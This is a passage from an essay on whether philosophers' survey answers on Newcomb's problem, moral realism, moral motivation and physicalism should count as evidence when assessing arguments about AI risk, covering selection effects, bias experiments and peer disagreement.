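The gap on Newcomb's problem may exist because studying decision theory convinces people that taking both boxes is right, or because people who already favor two boxes are more likely to study decision theory. Bourget and Chalmers think there may be a case for giving specialists extra weight where specializing shapes their views, but they can't tell from their data how often it does.

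Among philosophers who took a side, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. Asked why the laws of physics seem suited to life, 74% of specialists attributed this to design, compared with 13% of other philosophers. Few atheists who learn these figures will feel much pressure to believe in God, because they will suspect that religious people are more likely to specialize in the field.

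Some arithmetic supports the suspicion. If philosophers of religion had started out with the same views as other philosophers, nearly three quarters of the atheists among them would have had to become theists to produce the present gap. If instead nobody had ever changed their mind, theists would have had to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to choose the field. That ratio is large, but a believer has an obvious reason to spend her life on arguments about God, and an atheist may think the question is closed.

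On Newcomb's problem, either explanation would require a smaller effect. It would be enough for half of the one-boxers who entered decision theory to have changed their minds, or for two-boxers to have been about three times as likely as one-boxers to enter it, and both are plausible.

A reader who dismisses the theists can still have a principled reason to trust the decision theorists, because prior opinions should have much less influence on who specializes in decision theory. Many people grow up with beliefs about God, but hardly anyone does with Newcomb's problem, and a view on that problem would be an odd reason to choose a career.

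However, people may choose a field because of traits that also incline them toward a particular answer. A student who likes formal proofs might enjoy decision theory and also be drawn to the proof-like argument for two boxes. Specializing in decision theory correlates about as strongly with preferring capitalism to socialism (0.15) as with favoring two boxes (0.13), and more strongly with the Humean view of practical reason (0.21). Studying Newcomb's problem is unlikely to have made anyone favor capitalism, so at least some of the differences between decision theorists and other philosophers probably have another source, such as an interest in economics.

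Specialists' answers deserve extra weight only if study moved the specialists toward the truth, rather than just changing their minds. A medical student in 1800 would have learned to trust bloodletting from teachers who trusted it. Decision theorists learn from other decision theorists, most of whom take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they might pass on a mistake in the same way.

### Undergraduates, faculty and decision theorists

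If studying philosophy makes people favor two boxes, those who have studied more of it should be more likely to do so. The LessWrong writer who saw philosophers' two-boxing as a reason to reconsider his own view made this comparison across several groups. The figures for philosophers are from 2009, and those for LessWrong readers are from the site's 2012 survey.

| Group | Number | One box (%) | Two boxes (%) | Two-boxers among those who chose (%) |
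|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18 | 16 | 47 |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21 | 31 | 60 |
| Decision theorists on the faculty | 31 | 26 | 61 | 70 |
| LessWrong readers | 1,183 | 61 | 7 | 10 |

Support for two-boxing rises from undergraduates to faculty to decision theorists, but only 75 undergraduates and 27 decision theorists chose a side. The difference between undergraduates and faculty is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, while the difference between faculty and decision theorists in 2009 could easily be due to chance. The apparent rise in two-boxing among decision theorists at higher-ranked departments, from 61% of 31 people in 2009 to 73% of 22 people in 2020, could also easily be due to chance.

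The comparison also doesn't track the same people over time. Most undergraduates never become professors, and those who do may have liked the standard arguments from the start. The writer himself points out that faculty have both learned more and been through more selection. A better test would be to ask the same students the question before their first course in decision theory and again after their doctorates. The closest evidence comes from the philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys, and the balance of their answers on Newcomb's problem did not change. If study does move people toward taking two boxes, it probably does so mostly before they get permanent jobs.

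The writer suspects that specialists would hold different views if they had read different work. Computer scientists have studied games between programs that can read each other's code before they choose. In these games, a program may do well by being visibly cooperative. He guesses that graduate students who read this work would shift toward one-boxing, though not nearly enough to match LessWrong. If he is right, the decision theorists' majority for two-boxing partly reflects what their teachers assigned.

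The same doubt applies to LessWrong. In a poll the writer ran there, 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, but almost everything they had read on the site about Newcomb's problem either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. One reader listed possible reasons for the site's near-consensus: readers may have seen better arguments than philosophers have, the site may have attracted people who already favored one-boxing, or readers may be copying its most admired author, Eliezer Yudkowsky. All of these could also explain a consensus among decision theorists, though the admired authors would be different.

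### Are the decision theorists simply wrong?

Another LessWrong contributor thought decision theorists were "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem, so he went through the 2020 answers field by field to see whether other philosophers did better. He ranked decision theory last because two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by the widest margin there. He judged the answers by how much money people would win, and one-boxers win more.

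His tables, which mostly cover the higher-ranked departments, are useful whether or not that standard is right. In 24 of the 26 other fields, more people favored two boxes than one, so the lead for two boxes does not come only from a small group of specialists. Two-boxers led among metaphysicians (44% to 32%), epistemologists (47% to 32%) and philosophers of language (47% to 25%), with samples of at least 100 people in each field. The two exceptions were ancient philosophy, where one-boxers led by about seven people to five, and aesthetics, where they led by about four to three.

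He guesses that historians, aestheticians and applied ethicists are less immersed in analytic philosophy and so think more like the general public, which tends to favor one box. Philosophers of gender, race and sexuality don't fit this pattern. They favored two boxes by 54% to 23%, though only 13 of them answered. He admits he thought of the explanation after seeing the results and has little confidence in it.

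Grading decision theorists by how often they take one box is a circular reason to ignore them, because it assumes an answer to the question they were consulted on. Two-boxers know that one-boxers usually end up richer, but they deny that this shows one-boxing is rational. A theist could use the same method to conclude that philosophers of religion are the best philosophers, since they are more likely than other philosophers to be theists.

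In an online argument about the survey, a one-boxer tried to avoid this circle by questioning the specialists' motives. He suggested that people who make a living from a debate may not want it to end, and that priests are not the best people to ask whether God exists. His opponent replied that decision theorists have plenty of other problems to work on. He added that most of them reject the argument about money despite knowing it very well, which suggests it is weaker than it looks. The one-boxer agreed that he should shift his view slightly towards theirs.

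A reader can discount specialists without arguing in a circle. One way is to study the best case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she finds a mistake in it, she has a reason to discount people who rely on that case, though she should still wonder why so many of them missed the mistake. Another way is to check how good the specialists' judgment is on other questions.

The LessWrong contributor also looked at decision theorists' answers to other questions and was impressed by how sensible they were. Only about one of the 12 who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, compared with 54% of all philosophers in those departments. Two thirds of 18 thought that personal identity depends on psychology, compared with 44% of all philosophers. By his own standards, this independent evidence about decision theorists is mostly favorable, and it should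 make him take their view of Newcomb's problem more seriously than he does. However, the samples are far too small to settle the matter.

This dispute makes little difference to most claims about AI, because the central argument for AI risk doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. In the ordinary version of the problem, someone who hedges between decision theories would take one box whether she based her credence on the 44% of all philosophers who favor doing so or the 22% of decision theorists who do. Someone who follows the most popular theory would take both boxes either way.

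### Testing philosophers' judgment directly

Experiments can test whether philosophical training protects people from obvious errors. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, reports one such experiment. Professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged moral scenarios, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree.

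It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Some of the philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit the cases they had just judged, instead of judging the cases by their principles.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They again varied the order of trolley cases, and they also described the same choice about a deadly disease in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were as easily swayed as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not help. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or who said they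 had held a stable opinion beforehand, did no better.

These results are strong evidence that specialists are not immune to irrelevant influences, at least when they judge particular cases. Specialists could still know more than other people. A doctor's advice might depend partly on whether a leaflet gives survival rates or death rates, but she would still know far more medicine than her patient.

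Of the four survey questions, Newcomb's problem is the most similar to the scenarios in these experiments, because it asks for a choice in a particular case. Changes in presentation seem to have reversed the majority choice among non-philosophers. The Schwitzgebel and Cushman experiments did not include Newcomb's problem, so it is still possible that decision theorists, who have usually worked through all four outcomes, would be harder to sway. An experimenter could test this by giving them differently worded versions.

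The other three questions are about general theories, which philosophers may have considered for years. The finding about double effect gives some reason to worry about realism and internalism too, since people may rely on their reactions to cases when choosing a theory. But the 2020 survey varied the order of its questions and found no strong effect on answers to any of the four.

For *The Psychology of Philosophy* (2021), David Yaden and Derek Anderson asked 314 professional philosophers the 30 questions from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, along with questions about their personality, well-being, habits and life experiences. They found little or no evidence that personality or demographic background predicts philosophical views. Some other factors did predict them, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Philosophers more interested in numbers were more likely to be physicalists,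 and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to hold non-realist or subjectivist views about morality.

Links like these may explain some of the differences between fields. If an interest in numbers attracts people to both decision theory and physicalism, decision theorists will tend to be physicalists even if nothing in their work supports physicalism. In 2009, decision theorists were more physicalist than philosophers in general.

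But a view isn't false or unreasonable just because it correlates with a trait. People who like numbers might be biased toward physical explanations, or they might better understand how well such explanations have worked. Drug use might make morality seem less objective, or people who already doubt that morality is objective might be more willing to break drug laws. The study can't separate these possibilities because it measured traits and opinions at the same time.

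The findings that Yaden and Anderson emphasize don't concern moral motivation or Newcomb's problem, but this is only weak evidence that psychological traits are unrelated to views on those topics. With 314 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.11 is hard to distinguish from chance even in a single test, and correcting for many tests raises that threshold. A study of this size would probably not have detected a correlation as weak as the 0.13 between specializing in decision theory and favoring two boxes.

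## Does lasting disagreement make philosophers' answers worthless as evidence?

Long training and a great deal of published argument have not brought philosophers to agree on any of the four positions. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should rely on what philosophers think about such questions. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If philosophers had a reliable method for answering a question, they would eventually agree on the answer.
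2. They have not agreed about moral realism, moral motivation, Newcomb's problem or physicalism.
3. So they have no reliable method for these questions, and their answers carry little information.

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, defends a general version of the second step, though he doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion. He claims that philosophers have converged much less on true answers to their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. By his count, mathematicians have solved about ten of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has an answer that all philosophers accept. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports the same lack of convergence more recently, despite long-term growth in the amount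 that philosophers publish.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether opinions are converging. People often call a question "big" because they still disagree about it, so a list of today's big questions will always show disagreement. Chalmers would like surveys from 1809 and 1909, which would show what became of the questions philosophers thought important then. He predicts they would show much less convergence than similar surveys of scientists.

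His explanation is that proofs and experiments start from premises that everyone in the field accepts, while arguments for big philosophical conclusions nearly always include a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, externalists about moral motivation point to amoralists, who seem to make moral judgments without being motivated by them, and internalists deny that these are genuine moral judgments. Both sides then refine their theories and continue to disagree.

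### From disagreement to scepticism

In *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, Kornblith concludes that his own opinions on most philosophical matters are unjustified. His main example is a dispute about what justifies a belief, whose two sides are also called internalism and externalism. He argues that he should suspend judgment about it whether or not philosophers are reliable. If they are, a close division among them gives him no reason to favor either side, and if they aren't, nobody, including him, has a good basis for an opinion.

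Kornblith exempts formal fields such as logic and decision theory, where he thinks experts have a good record of reaching agreement on the truth. His example is Newcomb's problem. Opinion was about evenly divided in 1969, but the philosopher Thomas Kelly later reported a significant shift toward taking both boxes. Kornblith treats this emerging consensus as strong evidence that taking both boxes is correct.

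The 2020 survey shows much less consensus on Newcomb's problem than Kornblith describes. Only 56% of the philosophers who chose a side favored two boxes. Decision theorists favored them by 35 to 10, but some of that lead may arise because people who already favor two boxes are more likely to enter the field. Kornblith distinguishes robust agreement from the kind found in fashion, where experts all favor one lapel width and then another. He thinks mathematicians could have rejected Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete only if their abilities had been utterly different. It is easier to imagine equally able decision theorists favoring one box because their teachers had assigned different reading.

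In *You Can't Trust a Philosopher*, Fumerton (2010) begins with an argument that seems to let him discount other philosophers' disagreement with him. If someone adds a column of figures and gets a different total from his, that should worry him only if he has reason to think the other person can add. Ten philosophers discussing a fundamental question are likely to hold ten incompatible positions, so most of them must be wrong, which gives him reason to doubt their reliability. But he is a philosopher too, so the same reasoning suggests that he is also unreliable.

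Jason Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, considers an outsider who has no philosophical opinions and wants to form true ones while avoiding false ones. Suppose everyone who studies consciousness comes to accept one of ten rival theories. If the outsider studies it too, she will probably accept a false theory. Brennan allows that philosophers might reasonably keep their views when others disagree, but this would give the outsider no reason to adopt any of them. Most people who consult the PhilPapers surveys to assess AI risk arguments are outsiders in this sense.

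Arguments based on ten rival theories are much weaker when applied to a question with two possible answers. If ten incompatible theories are equally popular, at least 90% of the people who hold them are wrong. But if moral realism is either true or false, either 70% or 30% of the philosophers who took a side in 2020 are right, so the split alone doesn't show that most of them are wrong.

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) argues that even agreement among philosophers would often be uninformative, because people judge evidence in ways that favor what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictitious studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own opinion more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people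 from this bias, and Smith thinks philosophy is especially exposed to it.

She concludes that we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance on many questions, which is weaker than showing that they don't. The bias tends to keep people near the opinion they started with, so its effect on the survey depends on where those opinions came from. Many people have convictions about morality before they study philosophy, but few have any about Newcomb's problem. The bias could still affect answers to that problem once a student forms a first impression.

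### What philosophers do agree on

Defenders of philosophy point to agreement on smaller questions. Chalmers says philosophers are good at ruling out specific theories and at establishing what follows from what. A standard example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right may have a justified true belief about the time, but she doesn't seem to know it. Cases like this, made famous by a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier, are supposed to have refuted the theory. Yet about 24% of the philosophers who answered the relevant question in 2020 still accepted or leaned toward the theory, so even this textbook refutation has not produced a consensus.

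Agreement about which conclusions follow from which premises would be more useful for judging AI risk. For example, an internalist and an externalist can agree that moral realism and internalism alone would not make a superintelligence safe, since its moral motivation might be weak. Nobody has surveyed philosophers on this point, but the reasoning is short enough for an outsider to check, and she can use it without deciding whether internalism is true.

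Another reply is that questions stop counting as philosophy once they are answered. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy as people found more precise methods for them. The questions that remain are therefore a biased sample of those philosophers have worked on. Judging philosophers by their disagreement on these questions is unfair, like judging a hospital's doctors by the recovery rate on its ward for untreatable illnesses.

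This explanation defends philosophy's reputation more than it supports using the survey as evidence, because a reader of the survey wants to know how reliable philosophers are on questions that are still open. Chalmers adds that the new sciences have often left the original question unanswered. Psychology, for example, has not done much to settle how the mind is related to the body. He also thinks the explanation leaves out why the remaining questions are so hard to resolve.

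### Reliable people can stay divided

The first step of the sceptical argument assumes that people with a reliable method would eventually agree. But a method can help people find the truth without helping them persuade anyone else. Suppose each of a hundred wine tasters can tell a real Burgundy from a copy 60% of the time, independently of the others. Those who get it right have no argument that would convince the rest. The group may therefore stay divided at about 60 to 40 however long they talk, even though the majority's verdict would be good evidence of whether the wine is real.

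*Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about philosophy's progress from pessimism about philosophers' reliability. The example of the tasters shows why the first doesn't imply the second. Members of a profession could get no closer to agreement in a century and still answer its questions correctly somewhat more often than chance.

The survey results limit how reliable philosophers can have been on the four questions. If the more popular answer is correct every time, an average of about 60% of the philosophers who took a side are right, and if the less popular answer is correct every time, about 40% are. On moral motivation, either 51% or 49% are right. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore nearly correct for that question, since an almost even split gives a reader little reason to prefer either answer. But on moral realism, philosophers could have been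 right 70% of the time and still be as divided as they are.

### Is the sceptical argument just more philosophy?

The claim that disagreement makes philosophers' answers worthless is itself a philosophical claim, and most philosophers seem to reject it. In 2020, 56.2% of those who answered said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, 32.5% said a little, and 3.6% said none. If disagreement discredits philosophical claims, it should discredit this one too.

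That reply shows that nobody should be certain of the sceptical argument, but it doesn't show that philosophers are reliable. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.5 that a philosopher's answer to some question is no better than a coin flip, and otherwise expects it to be right 60% of the time. Overall, she should expect it to be right 55% of the time. One philosopher's answer is still evidence for her, but it is weaker, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 instead of the 1.5 it would have if she rejected the sceptical argument completely.

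A larger share of philosophers said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge (56.2%) than said there has been a lot of progress (41.7%), though only the question about progress went to everyone. Both answers can be true. Chalmers thinks a philosopher can know from a good argument that a conclusion is true even if her colleagues reject it, but that the profession as a whole would not know it, because collective knowledge requires some agreement. Respondents may also have been thinking of small questions, since the survey didn't ask specifically about the big ones. So even if they are right that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, it doesn't follow that they know whether moral realism is true.

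### An externalist learns of the split

Coliva (2024), in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, separates the lack of convergence from the problem of peer disagreement, which concerns what one person should believe when equally well-placed people disagree with her. Suppose Ruth has studied moral motivation for years and has a credence of 0.9 in externalism. She then learns that 41% of the philosophers who answered in 2020 favored internalism and 39% externalism.

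Conciliationism is the view that someone who learns that equally qualified people disagree with her should move her credence toward theirs. The philosopher David Christensen supports it with a case about a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads and get different figures. Neither can reasonably assume that the other made the mistake. If 17 equally good friends had all reached the same figure and an 18th had reached a different one, the 18th should conclude that she was wrong.

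Ruth's case is more like an evenly divided table of diners. If she thinks the other philosophers are as likely to be right as she is, and gives each opinion equal weight, her credence in externalism should fall to about 0.49, the externalists' share of those who took a side. Kornblith would tell her to suspend judgment. The friends in the restaurant can check the sum again and soon agree, but Ruth and her opponents have already spent years checking their arguments, so she may have to suspend judgment for the rest of her career.

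This is compatible with the result that an even split has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and so leaves a credence unchanged, because the two results apply to different starting credences. Ruth's 0.9 already includes her own assessment of the arguments, which a conciliationist counts as one more opinion among many. If her credence was 0.5 before she studied the arguments, an even split takes her back to about 0.5.

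Adam Elga, who also gives equal weight to peers' views, thinks people often have fewer peers than they suppose. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about so many related issues that neither has grounds to think the other's moral judgment is as good as her own. Kornblith answers that they still agree about a great deal. Each would reject a murderous sociopath's opinions on almost every moral question, but neither regards her friend that way.

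Elga's point probably won't let Ruth dismiss the internalists. In the 2020 survey, the strongest correlation listed between internalism and any other philosophical view was only 0.22, so internalists are not a separate camp that disagrees with her about everything. Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* quotes Christensen making a similar point. The people who disagree with him on one issue often agree with him on another, so he can't reasonably think that his allies on any one issue are unusually smart or honest.

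Kelly (2006) resists conciliationism in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. As Kornblith presents Kelly's view, Ruth should look at the arguments and ignore how many people accept each side. A tyrant who killed everyone inclined to dissent would create unanimity but would not improve the survivors' arguments. So if the arguments really support a credence of 0.9, Ruth should keep it. Kornblith objects that she and her opponents disagree about what the arguments support, so telling her to follow them amounts to telling her to trust her own assessment over an equally good philosopher's.

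Kelly later defended a more moderate position, the total evidence view, which counts both the arguments and other people's opinions of them. If the arguments strongly support externalism, Ruth might reasonably end up at 0.7 (an invented number). If she has misjudged them, she should end up lower, perhaps below 0.5. The view is a plausible account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it doesn't help her much in practice, because she already thinks she has judged the arguments correctly.

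On a steadfast view, she may keep her 0.9. Sometimes this is clearly right. Chalmers says that no number of colleagues who denied the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. But few externalists would claim to know externalism that directly. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a book by the philosopher Tőzsér, says the drawback of staying steadfast in such cases is that a philosopher has to believe she alone saw what a great many brilliant opponents missed.

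Ruth might also say that both sides are being rational. In 2020, 70.2% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19.4% thought they can't. Keith Lehrer took the minority's side in 1976, arguing that people who share information and have some respect for each other's judgment should revise their opinions until they agree. If the majority is right, Ruth can rationally keep her view. But that is little help to anyone using the survey, because if careful people can reach either answer from the same evidence, one person's answer is a weaker sign of which answer the evidence supports.

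Unlike Ruth, a reader who has never studied moral motivation has no assessment of her own to defend. *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett 2015) distinguishes two principles. One is to believe whatever is most probable on all the evidence, including other people's opinions. The other is to rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes one's beliefs less likely to be true. Ruth may want to follow the second principle in her research, but someone estimating the risk from AI needs the first.

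### Defending a view without believing it

Philosophers who accept conciliationism can still defend controversial views. Sanford Goldberg suggests that they speculate, which means regarding a view as more likely than not while admitting that the evidence is too weak for belief. Barnett objects that this fails when there are more than two options. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, a conciliationist should have a credence of about a third in each, so she couldn't speculate that her favorite was true. Helen Beebee proposes a more modest aim than knowledge, which is to find coherent positions that withstand criticism.

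Barnett proposes that philosophers set aside what their colleagues think when choosing which view to defend. He imagines a team of five people who each solve a logic problem alone and then vote on the answer. One member is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, all independently. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone defers to the best member, but about 93% of the time if they all vote for the answers they reached themselves. A weaker member can therefore help the team by voting for her own answer even if, after learning the best member's answer, she thinks hers is probably wrong.

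If philosophers answer according to how the arguments seem to them, setting aside their colleagues' disagreement, an "accept" answer in the survey doesn't reveal much about their credences. Barnett describes a physicalist, Pat, who finds that most of her colleagues have become dualists. Her overall credence in physicalism might fall below 0.5, but the arguments for it still seem better to her, and Barnett thinks it would be strange for her to stop being a physicalist. She could reasonably answer "physicalism", and the results wouldn't show her doubts.

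On the other hand, answers like Pat's are better evidence than answers that philosophers have already adjusted to match their colleagues' views. If every respondent had moved toward the majority before answering, a reader who counted the answers would count the majority's opinion twice. Pat's answer is still not independent in the way the logic team's votes are, because she has read the same arguments as her colleagues, even though she ignores their conclusions.

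### Back to the prior

If a reader fully accepts the sceptical argument and gives the survey no weight, she is left with her prior credence in each premise of the AI risk arguments. The sceptical argument gives her no reason to lower that credence, but she needs reasons for holding it too.

The prior can make a large difference. In the invented case where the risk is 10% if the convergence thesis is false and zero if it is true, a reader with a prior of 0.05 in the thesis should put the risk at 9.5%, while one with a prior of 0.6 should put it at 4%. Discounting philosophers doesn't show which reader is right. To defend their priors, both would probably have to argue about moral truth and motivation, which are philosophical questions that the philosophers they discounted have more practice with.

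*unreliable philosophy* (2012), a blog post responding to Brennan, asks whether there is a better alternative to doing philosophy as well as we can. There may be one for some premises, because experiments on trained models can provide evidence about which goals AI systems are likely to have. But a reader who dismisses 1,785 philosophers for lacking a reliable method has the same reason to doubt her own reading of Bostrom or Dung.

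The case for AI risk rests partly on disputed philosophy, but ignoring it until philosophers agree would in effect give the disputed premises a credence of zero, which a lack of consensus doesn't justify. Reassuring arguments rest on disputed philosophy too. A reader who took her credence in the convergence thesis from the survey, at 0.36, would put the risk in the invented case at 6.4%. If she set the thesis aside because philosophers disagree about it, her estimate would rise to 10%. Much of the argument for AI risk also doesn't depend on any of the four positions, so uncertainty about them is no reason to ignore that part.

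A lack of consensus also doesn't mean that each disputed claim has a 50% chance of being true. Applying that rule to the convergence thesis gives a risk of 5%. Applying it instead to each of the five premises of the convergence argument, and treating them as independent, gives the argument a credence of 1/32 and puts the risk at about 9.7%. The rule can't be right in both cases unless the thesis is likely to be true for some other reason.

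The result also depends on how many options there are. Dividing credence equally between moral realism and anti-realism gives realism 0.5, but dividing it equally among the five options in the survey's more detailed question about morality gives the two plainly realist options a total of 0.4. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, argues that when three or more views compete, a person will have a higher proportion of true beliefs if she disbelieves each of them. If the five options are incompatible, someone who rejected them all would be wrong about at most one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement treats suspending judgment as a third attitude, alongside belief and disbelief. A person who suspends judgment may have no definite credence.

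Why philosophers disagree can matter as much as the fact that they do. Chalmers discusses the possibility that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions, in which case more intelligent artificial beings might succeed. That would support the premise that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths there are. He also considers, with some sympathy, the view that moral questions have no objective answers to converge on. If so, lasting moral disagreement would be evidence against moral realism, and the convergence argument would fail at its first premise. But as Chalmers points out, the absence of moral truths would not explain why philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true.
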